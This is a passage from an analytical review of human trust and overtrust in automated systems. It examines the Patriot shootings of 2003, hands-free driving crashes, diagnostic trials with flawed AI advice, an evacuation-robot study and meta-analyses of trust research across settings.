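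Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between *small-world* problems, in which people can list the options, possible circumstances and consequences, and *large-world* problems, in which they cannot. They argue that calibration makes sense only in small worlds. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, and nobody can say in advance which path will not lead to an injury. It also requires a stable standard, but people's goals and preferences often develop while they decide, and the AI itself may change them. Finally, it takes the options as given, although the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Relying on the AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty, and researchers who ask only whether people trusted it correctly will overlook the others. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help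 people work out their goals and options, as well as choose between them.

The best reply also comes from decision theory. Benk and Sokol attribute it to two papers by Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who want researchers to define the decision fully, including the value of each outcome, and then compare people's choices with the best possible ones. This benchmark can account for the greater harm of a missed tumour and show where people go wrong. In the 100-case example, the person who follows advice at random gets 16 fewer answers right than the ideal. They lose two of these by not always following the advice and the other 14 by failing to recognise when it is bad.

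On this view, the hiker's story is a case of poor calibration after all. The tool deserved trust about distance but little trust about which course was safest in a storm, which was what the hiker needed to know. A hiker who had distinguished the two questions would have looked for other advice.

Benk and Sokol respond that this approach works only once someone has settled what the decision is about, which is often the hardest part. They are right, but this only limits where calibration is useful, and they accept that it is useful for well-defined problems. Many safety-critical systems have a narrow job that engineers define in advance, such as detecting a pedestrian or keeping the pressure in a vessel below a limit. Operators can be right or wrong about how well a system does such a job, and it is important that they are right.

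The objection is stronger for systems that give open-ended advice. In a bad storm, a grid operator may have to decide which district will lose power. Even if the AI adviser predicts the load on each line very accurately, and the operator trusts those predictions as much as their accuracy warrants, the predictions do not determine whether the operator should cut off a factory or a suburb.

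## How too much or too little trust leads to harm

An operator can trust a machine too much for years without consequences, because nothing happens until the machine fails. Overtrust leads to an accident through a chain of events:

1. The operator expects the machine to be right.
2. The operator therefore checks it less.
3. The machine fails, and the operator misses the failure.
4. The operator notices the problem too late to recover.
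5. The failure injures or kills someone.

The sequence of events that leads from too much or too little trust to harm can be interrupted at any point. For example, a plant operator can miss a rise in pressure for ten minutes without causing damage if the vessel takes an hour to reach its limit, but a driver on a fast road may have two seconds to react.

Checking a system less can be reasonable when the system is more reliable. Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses one failure in ten. Over 100,000 hours, the controller fails 100 times and the operator misses ten of those failures. A better controller fails once in 10,000 hours, or ten times over the same period, and its more relaxed operator misses four of those failures. The plant is safer with the better controller even though its operator is less watchful. Investigators therefore need more than evidence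 that an operator had stopped checking to conclude that the operator trusted the system too much.

Undertrust leads to harm when users come to expect little of a system because it gives false alarms or behaves in ways they don't understand. They ignore its warnings or switch it off, and nobody acts in time when a real danger arises that the system would have caught.

The same people can trust a system too much at first and too little later. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people new to an automated aid assumed it was good and used it even when their own judgment was better. After some experience with the aid, people used it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own eliminated the underuse.

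After an accident, investigators can often establish that an operator failed to check a machine, but they can seldom tell what the operator thought of it. If they infer trust from the missing check and then use trust to explain the missing check, their reasoning is circular. To show that trust was a cause, they need separate evidence of the operator's attitude and a reason to think that a more sceptical operator would have done better in the same situation.

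### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

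The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. It states that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. But doctrine and training made up only one of eight contributory factors. Others included:

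- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from around the world and not just the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could not see the wider picture in the air.

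If the Tornado's identification equipment had worked, the aircraft would have survived however much the Patriot crew trusted their computer. But the inquiry also found that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but if the computer's original classification had been correct, waiting could have killed them. The US investigation found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the failed identification equipment among several (Caplin, 2004).

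The F/A-18 shooting happened differently, according to *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18.

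Razin and Alexander treat both shootings as cases in which operators had time to question the computer but had been trained to trust it. That describes the Tornado shooting fairly well, but in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, nobody made a decision to fire based on the computer's output. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what that mode would do. The standby rule, which made the order ambiguous, was a response to reduced trust. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the interceptor after launch, when, in the board's view, there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight bias.

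The system's low overall error rate could also have misled crews about the risk of a mistake when they were about to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so a crew could truthfully have been told that the system almost never mistakes a friend for an enemy. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets, and two were friendly, so once the computer had identified a target and a crew was ready to fire, the chance of a mistake was closer to 18 percent. Eleven cases are too few for a precise rate, but friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a rare error could account for a large share of the targets.

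There is evidence of overtrust apart from the shootings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that Patriot units had a culture of trusting the system "without question". Tests had shown that the system misclassified targets, but operators' training never covered this. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had also warned the Army against relying on automatic mode, and one of the investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This evidence concerns the institution, though, and does not show what the crew members thought. Even the phrase "absolute trust in automation" came from the general who commissioned Hawley's study, so it was as much a premise of the study as a finding.

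Other accounts stress skill, understanding or software. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, emphasises that operators did not understand how the system worked. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the malfunction.

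These accounts can all be partly right. A crew that can no longer read the air picture has little basis for questioning the computer's output, however much or little they trust it. Overtrust probably contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but it is a poor explanation for the loss of the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board warns that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes.

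### Hands-free driving

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but its driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night while their drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. The two crashes killed three people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) found that neither the cars nor their drivers braked or swerved.

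In the San Antonio crash, the driver was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and at 75 mph he had about 12 seconds to see the stopped car. A camera inside the Ford monitored his eyes, and the system warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash that he was looking away. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A 0.2-second glance was enough to reset the system's five-second timer, so the system classed him as attentive and gave no further warning.

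The NTSB cites a simulator experiment that shows how little time such a driver has to recover. Drivers looked up from a task inside the car to find a hazard about 2.5 seconds away. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

The NTSB concludes that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction and "overreliance" on the automation. It defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed. This definition describes the driver's behavior without explaining it. The NTSB investigators did not interview him, although the police and Ford did. They inferred complacency partly from evidence that he understood the system's limitations. That could also be evidence against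 complacency, because a driver who knows that the car may not stop for a stationary vehicle does not have an exaggerated belief in its abilities. Perhaps he had come to expect no trouble after thousands of uneventful miles, despite knowing the limitations. Or he might have looked at the screen just as much in a car without the automation.

Studies of other drivers make this last explanation less likely. The NTSB cites research on real roads in which drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with partial automation than when driving manually. Automation seems to change what drivers do, but they may become distracted because they have free hands and little to do, not because they trust the car more.

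Trust is even harder to isolate in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19, when the legal standard for impairment is 0.08. The car was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the system could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case was still pending.

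The NTSB attributes her disengagement at least partly to overreliance, because she seemed to have positioned the phone to avoid warnings and had received a warning 26 seconds before the crash. This is reasonable, since a driver who evades the camera probably expects the car to manage without her. But alcohol also makes people take risks, and the NTSB did not interview her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise.

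The technology also failed to prevent either crash. The NTSB thinks both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. In Philadelphia, the system detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, according to recorded data. The NTSB (2026) added that drivers could set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit and could disable automatic emergency braking.

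The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has also been investigating BlueCruise (Carrier Management, 2026). When NHTSA expanded its investigation in January 2025, it reported that the system was designed not to respond to apparent stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for objects that were not there. In 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after finding that the car's checks on driver engagement were too weak for how much the system let drivers do. Both findings concern design, but weak checks cause harm by letting drivers stop paying attention, so design and overtrust can both be part of the explanation.

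Crash totals cannot show how often overtrust is to blame, because they do not record what the drivers believed. Razin and Alexander write that overtrust has likely caused more than 700 crashes, and that Teslas account for 91 percent of crashes related to self-driving. These figures are also of little use for judging risk without the number of miles that people drove with the system on.

Manufacturers also differ in how they learn about crashes. Ford reported 35 crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. Of the 24 reports with a known source, 16 came from drivers or their representatives. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks after it happened. A company whose cars automatically transmit more crash data may report more crashes even if its drivers trust the system no more than other drivers do.

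### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In an experiment, unlike in a crash investigation, researchers can control whether the machine is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. Half the doctors were offered sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

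Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 7.3 to 20.7). The trial was small, but its result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result shows that the quality of advice affects doctors' diagnoses, but it does not show how much harm the flawed advice did, because no group worked without AI. If doctors would have scored 75 percent on their own, sound advice would have raised their scores by about ten points and flawed advice would have lowered them by only about two. If they would have scored 84 percent on their own, nearly all of the gap between scores with sound advice and scores with flawed advice would be harm from the flawed advice.

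*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision when they followed incorrect advice. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20 percent would rise to about 25 percent.

Doctors can also accept a wrong diagnosis from a model they don't trust much, either because the diagnosis is plausible or because they don't know enough about the disease to reject it. Researchers could test this by giving every doctor the same wrong advice, but telling some that it came from a model with an excellent record and others that it came from a mediocre one. If the two groups accepted it equally often, trust in the model would be a poor explanation. A doctor who lacks the knowledge to spot an error needs a second opinion or a better reference book, and warnings about overtrust would be little help.

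### The evacuation robot

In a well-known demonstration of overtrust, published in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide each of 26 participants to a meeting room. The robot performed poorly on the way for half of them. Later, a smoke alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot directed people towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

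The researchers also tested other failures with smaller groups. In one test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

These results show that a recent failure did not stop people from following the robot, but they are weaker evidence of what people believed about it. The participants were in an unfamiliar building and had to decide quickly, and the robot was presented as an emergency guide. Some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, or that following the robot was part of the study. Others may have thought that a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room might still be able to find the emergency exits.

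A comparison with a simple illuminated arrow would help. If people followed the arrow just as often, the experiment would show that they follow instructions in an emergency, rather than that they trust robots too much. Researchers could also tell people beforehand that the robot's map of the exits was out of date, which would make following it harder to justify.

### False alarms and protection that people switch off

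Fighter pilots sometimes hit the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of their height. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out during training in Arizona.

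Pilots often fly low on purpose, so a cautious system would repeatedly take control from pilots who were safe. These *nuisance activations* could spoil an attack or endanger another aircraft. The designers therefore made the system wait until the last moment and prioritized avoiding harm and interference over preventing collisions.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that avoiding nuisances was a prominent factor in pilots' trust in automation. One pilot predicted that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off and lose its protection. This prediction is consistent with other research the paper cites, which found that frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarms.

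Pilots who ignore an alarm that is usually false may have judged it correctly. Suppose ten out of 100,000 low passes would end in a crash. A system detects all ten but also intervenes in 0.5 percent of the safe passes, or about 500. Only 2 percent of its interventions are necessary, so a pilot who assumes that any one of them is unnecessary will nearly always be right. If the designers reduce unnecessary interventions to 0.01 percent of safe passes, about ten remain, and half of all interventions are necessary.

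The first system has a reliability problem, so pilots who doubt it have calibrated their trust. Switching it off may still be a mistake, because a crash is far worse than an interrupted pass. "Undertrust" better describes pilots who expect 500 false interventions from the second system because of their experience with the first.

Reducing false alarms may also leave a gap in protection. For example, NHTSA found that the rule that prevented unnecessary braking at high speed also prevented BlueCruise from responding to some stationary cars. Similarly, an aircraft system that waits too long might fail to pull up in time. A low false-alarm rate therefore makes a system more acceptable, but does not prove that it is safer.

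Institutions can also lose trust in a system, as the Air Force did with the Patriot. According to Hawley, after the second shooting the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of use. No more missiles came, so nobody died because of the decision. It seems reasonable, given that two of the 11 targets had been friendly aircraft. But if Iraq had fired again, it might have become a standard example of undertrust.

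### Whether trust explains accidents

Accident reports often mention trust alongside workload, poor displays, inadequate training, lost skill and the limits of human vigilance. Any of these can result in a record that shows only that the machine failed and the person did nothing. Experimenters can separate their effects by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
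|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | What people learn about the machine's past failures | People who learn of failures check more and catch more errors |
| Workload | The number of other tasks | With fewer tasks, people catch more errors although their trust is unchanged |
| Poor display | How clearly the screen shows a failure | A clearer screen helps people who trust the machine equally |
| Inadequate training | Practice at recognising failures, compared with a simple warning that they happen | Practice helps much more than the warning |
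| Lost skill | How recently people have done the task by hand | People who are out of practice detect the failure but handle it badly |
| Limits of vigilance | The length of the watch and how rare failures are | People miss more in long, quiet watches even if they distrust the machine |

Some evidence supports the explanations that do not involve trust. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people with no automation to trust watched short driving scenes and looked for obvious hazards. When hazards appeared in only 1 percent of scenes, people missed them in 57 percent of trials. A driver on an empty road at night might also miss a stopped car because hazards are rare there.

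Displays and operator skill also affect the risk of harm. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to excessive reliance even among highly trained users such as pilots. Qadir and Mumtaz describe a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17 percent worse in an exam without it. These students may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one, but an operator who lacked the skill for either reason would struggle to take over from a machine.

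The causes also interact. Someone who trusts a machine will practise less by hand, and someone who has lost the skill has more reason to depend on the machine. Investigators therefore may not be able to assign an accident to a single cause. They could still record more evidence, such as where a driver looked on earlier trips with the automation on and off, how the driver responded to earlier warnings, and what the driver said about the system before the crash. The NTSB had only five seconds of detailed eye data from the San Antonio car.

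Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In later tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially in situations they had not trained for. Hawley gives no rates, so the changes may have made such mistakes less common. But if blind trust had been the whole problem, teaching crews to doubt the computer should have done more to solve it.

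## Why findings from one setting do not carry over to another

Much of the research on trust in machines is based on studies of people who spend about an hour on a task the researchers designed. Staff in a hospital or an air force would often respond differently, because people's trust in a machine depends on their background, their task and the organisation they work for, as well as on the machine.

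### Three layers of trust

After reviewing 127 studies, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted these influences into three layers. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, summarise them for power-grid control rooms:

- *Dispositional trust* is a general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or situation.
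- *Situational trust* depends on the present circumstances.
- *Learned trust* is a person's evaluation of a system, drawn from past experience and current use.

Research findings on trust are hard to transfer because they depend partly on who took part, the circumstances, and what the participants had seen the machine do. Suppose a nurse works with an alarm that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse is wary of machines in general, has twelve patients to watch tonight, and has seen the alarm give two correct warnings this month. If the nurse moves to the children's ward, the workload changes at once but the wariness stays the same. The trust learned from those correct warnings also remains at first, but it may be misplaced because the alarm may perform differently on children.

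### The person, the task and the organisation

People's general attitude to automation seems to be more closely related to their trust in some systems than in others. In a pilot survey described in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, Hopko and Mehta (2021) found that this attitude was more closely related to trust in decision aids and cybersecurity tools than to trust in vehicles, robots or medical devices. Biswas and colleagues found that people who trusted automation more in general expected an AI assistant to be more accurate. That assistant was a decision aid, so the effect might be weaker for a car.

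Findings can also differ because participants have different levels of experience. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes that trust can follow an inverted U, rising with experience up to a point and then falling. A study comparing students with junior doctors could therefore correctly find that experience increases trust, while one comparing junior doctors with consultants could correctly find that it reduces trust.

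Professional culture also affects what people mean by trust. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in UK defence and security. Less senior people, mostly in land forces, tended to describe trust as handing over control completely. Pilots tended to trust a system only if they could take control themselves, and technical staff preferred to keep evaluating it as they worked with it. The pattern is plausible, but it has exceptions, and ten interviews are too few to establish how common each view is. The interviewee who said "I trust something because I'm told to" was a regulator with 23 years in the Air Force, and an Army major gave examples of both complete trust and trust based on personal control.

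A task's risk, time pressure, workload and feedback all affect how much people trust a system. According to *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, people consistently have more confidence in AI for low-stakes work such as sorting data than for healthcare, criminal justice or autonomous transport. The effect of a task's difficulty is less predictable. Ranes and colleagues cite some research in which people use automation more when a task is hard, and other research in which they use it less because they feel more vulnerable or less in control.

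An organisation influences how much its staff rely on a system by deciding who answers for a failure. A radiologist who is personally liable for a missed tumour has a reason to check a program's results even if they trust it. A radiologist whose hospital requires a written explanation for every disagreement with the program has a reason to accept its results. The two would use the program differently even if they trusted it equally. Researchers have paid less attention to the organisation's influence than to the machine and its user. *An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise* sorts earlier research on the causes of trust in AI into performance, transparency, appearance, voice, interaction, emotion and personality, none of which covers the user's employer.

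### Four settings compared

The table gives typical conditions in four settings where people depend on machines. Each setting has exceptions. For example, a nurse on a ward may have only seconds to respond to a ventilator alarm.

| | Military cockpit | Private car | Hospital ward | Power-grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts the system | Pilot and crew | Driver | Doctors and nurses | Control-room operator |
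| For what goal | To complete the mission and return safely | To arrive safely with less effort | To diagnose and treat patients correctly | To keep the power on and equipment within its limits |
| Time to intervene | Seconds near the ground, longer for fuel or navigation | Often a few seconds | Minutes to days | Minutes in an emergency, longer for planning |
| How soon errors show | Usually within seconds or minutes | At once if the car drifts, but a weakness in detecting obstacles may stay hidden for years | Hours to months, and sometimes never | Minutes after an action, but a plan for a possible failure may never face a test |
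| Usual training | Years of training, with simulators and regular checks | A licence for ordinary driving, and perhaps a manual or tutorial for the automation | Long clinical training, but often only a short introduction to the system | Training in procedures and emergency drills |

In many laboratory experiments, participants see the right answer after each trial, which is closer to the feedback pilots get in a cockpit than to what clinicians get on a hospital ward. Drivers of private cars have little training and little time to intervene, and they can rarely see the car's most dangerous weaknesses. A display that helps trained pilots calibrate their trust might fail with drivers because it may depend on knowledge they lack.

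### One finding followed across the settings

People generally trust a machine more when it is more reliable. Razin and Alexander also report a reliability threshold, between 70 and 85 percent depending on the task, below which users cannot establish initial trust in a system. This suggests improving reliability from 70 to 90 percent should matter a great deal.

The automation's reliability made no detectable difference to how much the aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues used it, possibly because each trial lasted only about five minutes. The researchers also set the reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how well it had to perform, so some of its failures may have been hard to notice. A pilot who flew with the same automation for months would have a better chance to learn how reliable it is.

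Hopko and Mehta, citing earlier work by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, write that 90 percent reliability may be acceptable for a diagnostic system but unacceptable for vehicle automation. Suppose a car has to brake for an obstacle 50 times a year. At 90 percent reliability it fails five times, and each time the driver has a few seconds to notice. But a program that misses ten tumours in 100 can still be useful if a radiologist examines every scan independently. If the radiologist also misses ten, and the misses are unrelated, both miss only about one of the 100.

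A model that was right 90 percent of the time in its developers' tests may do worse in a hospital with older patients or different scanners. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) calls such a change *dataset shift* and gives demographics and sensor resolution as possible causes. If the staff do not find out which diagnoses were wrong, their trust may stay at a level that suited the earlier setting.

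In a grid control room, it can be unclear what "90 percent reliable" means. Wenskovitch and colleagues evaluated a tool that uses a neural network, a type of model that learns from data, to recommend what operators should do if a piece of equipment fails. There is usually more than one way to prevent an overload, so the researchers could not simply count correct answers. They used three measures:

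- how long the operator took to put a plan into effect;
- how many changes the plan made to the grid, and how large they were;
- how far the grid remained outside its operating limits.

One plan might be quick and simple but leave a line slightly overloaded, while another fixes the overload by restarting a generator. Someone has to decide how to weigh these results before calling either plan a success. Greater reliability may well increase trust in all four settings, but a percentage from one setting is little help in predicting the level of trust in another.

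### What meta-analyses say about context

Meta-analyses might show how much context matters. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. It reports comparisons as *g*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Type of factor | Comparisons (*g*) | Correlations (*r*) |
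|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The environment | Too few results | Too few results |

A *g* of about 0.5 means that the average person in the more trusting group trusts the machine more than roughly 69 percent of the other group do. By this measure, personal factors matter almost as much as machine factors. But the squared correlations suggest that a typical machine factor accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in trust, and a typical personal factor for less than 3 percent. The two columns draw on different sets of results, so the contrast may partly reflect which factors researchers chose to study by comparing groups and which by measuring correlations.

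The empty row matters most to anyone who wants to apply the findings elsewhere. It is empty because researchers had published too few results on the environment to calculate an average, so the environment's effect could be large or small.

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* combined data from 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and their shared context were all statistically significant predictors of trust. Some of these predictors had nothing to do with how well the AI performed. A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small, or differ between AI used in a hospital and AI used in a car.

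Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of AI and tested whether the results varied with a study's design and setting. Yu groups such differences under "study artifacts", features of the research that might distort a result. That makes sense for estimating a general relationship, but a hospital manager wants to know what happens in one particular setting.

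There is much more research on trust between people, but it has a similar weakness. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,185 effect sizes from 338 studies and argue that earlier models neglected context. Yet they left "task type" and "environment" out of their initial search terms and added them only at the analysis stage, reasoning that researchers cannot control these factors or assign them at random. Researchers cannot control some parts of context, such as a country's liability law, but they can easily vary how much time or work they give participants.

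A driving study and a hospital study usually differ in their machines, participants and questionnaires, so if trust also differs, nobody can tell which of these is responsible. Pooling studies from different settings therefore cannot replace randomized experiments. Jones and colleagues, for example, chose at random which students got feedback, so they could tell that feedback caused the difference they found.

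### Volunteers and trained staff

Few researchers have studied AI in safety-critical industries with the people who would use it. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, searched two databases for such studies published since 2011. Of 481 articles, 13 qualified. Eight were about healthcare, and none was about aviation or grid control.

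The drop from 481 articles to 13 overstates the shortage, because the researchers also excluded articles without a concrete AI system or a connection to safety-critical work. Only four of the 13 systems tested were commercial products, and the rest were prototypes or proofs of concept. Most of the studies measured users' opinions; far fewer used objective measures such as task results. So even when the intended users took part, they were often giving opinions about a system that was not yet part of their work.

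Online volunteers usually have even less at stake. People who watch a video of a car failing to slow for a pedestrian are in no danger. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that research on robots often defines trust as making oneself vulnerable but then overlooks the role of vulnerability.

Researchers cannot easily predict which way the lack of risk biases the results. Volunteers who lose nothing by accepting bad advice may accept more of it than a doctor would. But a volunteer with only one task has time to check the advice, while a nurse with twelve patients may not. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to predict staff behavior from volunteers' results.

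Using professionals solves only some of these problems. Hopko and Mehta warn that pilots, drivers and other workers may be more likely than anonymous volunteers to answer safety questions the way their employer or society expects. Professionals are also hard to recruit. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 participants, Ranes and colleagues had 17, and Wenskovitch and colleagues tried their method on one. A single expert can point out a confusing screen, but one person is too small a sample to show how much grid operators in general would trust the tool.

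The aviators scored about one point higher for every extra 10 percent of the time that they used automation, but did not feel less busy. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. This could be a habit from flight training, in which case ordinary volunteers might have relaxed more, but the experiment included none for comparison. It was also a simulation, with no risk of a real crash. A useful next step would be to give aviators and ordinary volunteers the same task, then follow the aviators as they use a similar system at work.

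### Different evidence for different people

People in the same organisation can reasonably trust the same machine to different degrees. Suppose military helicopters carry a system that spots survivors in the sea, and it fails on one flight in 1,000. A pilot who makes 100 flights a year has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures that year. A commander responsible for 5,000 flights should expect about five failures, and a regulator overseeing 100,000 should expect about 100. If each judges the system only by the failures they hear about, the pilot will probably trust it most.

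The pilot, the commander, the regulator and the public also have different decisions to make about a search-and-rescue system. Razin and Alexander write that operators need to understand what a system is for and when they can expect it to work, but have less need to know exactly how it works. The pilot might want to know whether rough water hides survivors from the system. The commander has to decide whether to send it on a mission, so needs to know how often searches succeed with and without it, and whether its use is lawful. The regulator needs evidence from all the conditions the approval covers, including rare ones that no single pilot will meet. The public may care most about whether the system works equally well for everyone, and who is responsible if it misses someone.

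Evidence that satisfies one of these groups can worry another. Razin and Alexander note that making a system fairer often requires some loss of performance. If engineers adjust the search system so that it finds children as reliably as adults, the total number of people it finds might fall slightly. The public might think the adjustment improved the system, while a commander might think it made the system worse.

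Responsibility also affects how much evidence people want. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard found that their interviewees accepted early faults in new technology, but senior officers, who answer for the consequences, were less willing to accept faults in an autonomous system that they might tolerate in ordinary software. Razin and Alexander describe an opposing pressure, in which leaders who have already invested in a programme may keep funding it after repeated failures. A survey that averaged the trust of pilots and commanders would hide both effects.

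### Separate vocabularies or a common core

The Australian workshop that Assaad describes recommended a vocabulary for trust in each context. This makes sense because people in different fields already use "trust" differently. Hopko and Mehta quote a definition for industrial robots that combines feeling physically safe near the robot with being able to predict its actions. Feeling physically safe matters to someone who works beside a robot arm, but it has little relevance to a program that reads scans. In Hopko and Mehta's survey, people also considered accuracy most important for medical devices and reliability most important for vehicles and robots.

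Separate vocabularies for each field would make it harder for fields to learn from one another. An air ambulance crew works with both aircraft and medical devices. If "overtrust" meant one thing in aviation and another in medicine, the crew's managers could not easily compare the two problems. A company that sells similar software to hospitals and power companies might have the same difficulty. Each field would also have to rediscover results that do carry over, such as the importance of feedback.

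Razin and Alexander recommend a shared glossary, and questionnaires and behavioural measures that researchers have validated in each field. Agreeing on the glossary is difficult. Doyle and colleagues asked experts from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence about trust and the barriers to adopting AI, and sorted 248 concepts from their answers into 33 groups. The resulting list of terms defines trust in AI in the context of "delegation without supervision". That definition might suit a drone that flies out of contact, but it fits a grid operator who approves every recommendation poorly.

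Definitions can also change as they move between fields. Wenskovitch and colleagues credit Lee and See with defining trust as a "belief" in situations of uncertainty and complexity, but Lee and See defined it as an attitude in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See treat beliefs as a cause of trust, so a questionnaire based on the altered definition could measure those beliefs instead of trust itself.

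A small common core with local measures is still the better choice. The core would distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reliance in the same way for every field. It would also require every study to state who trusted the system, to do what, under which conditions and with what at stake. Each field could then choose its own questions and standard of good performance. A hospital ward might record how often nurses override a sepsis alarm and what happens to those patients, while a control room might record how often operators change a recommended plan.

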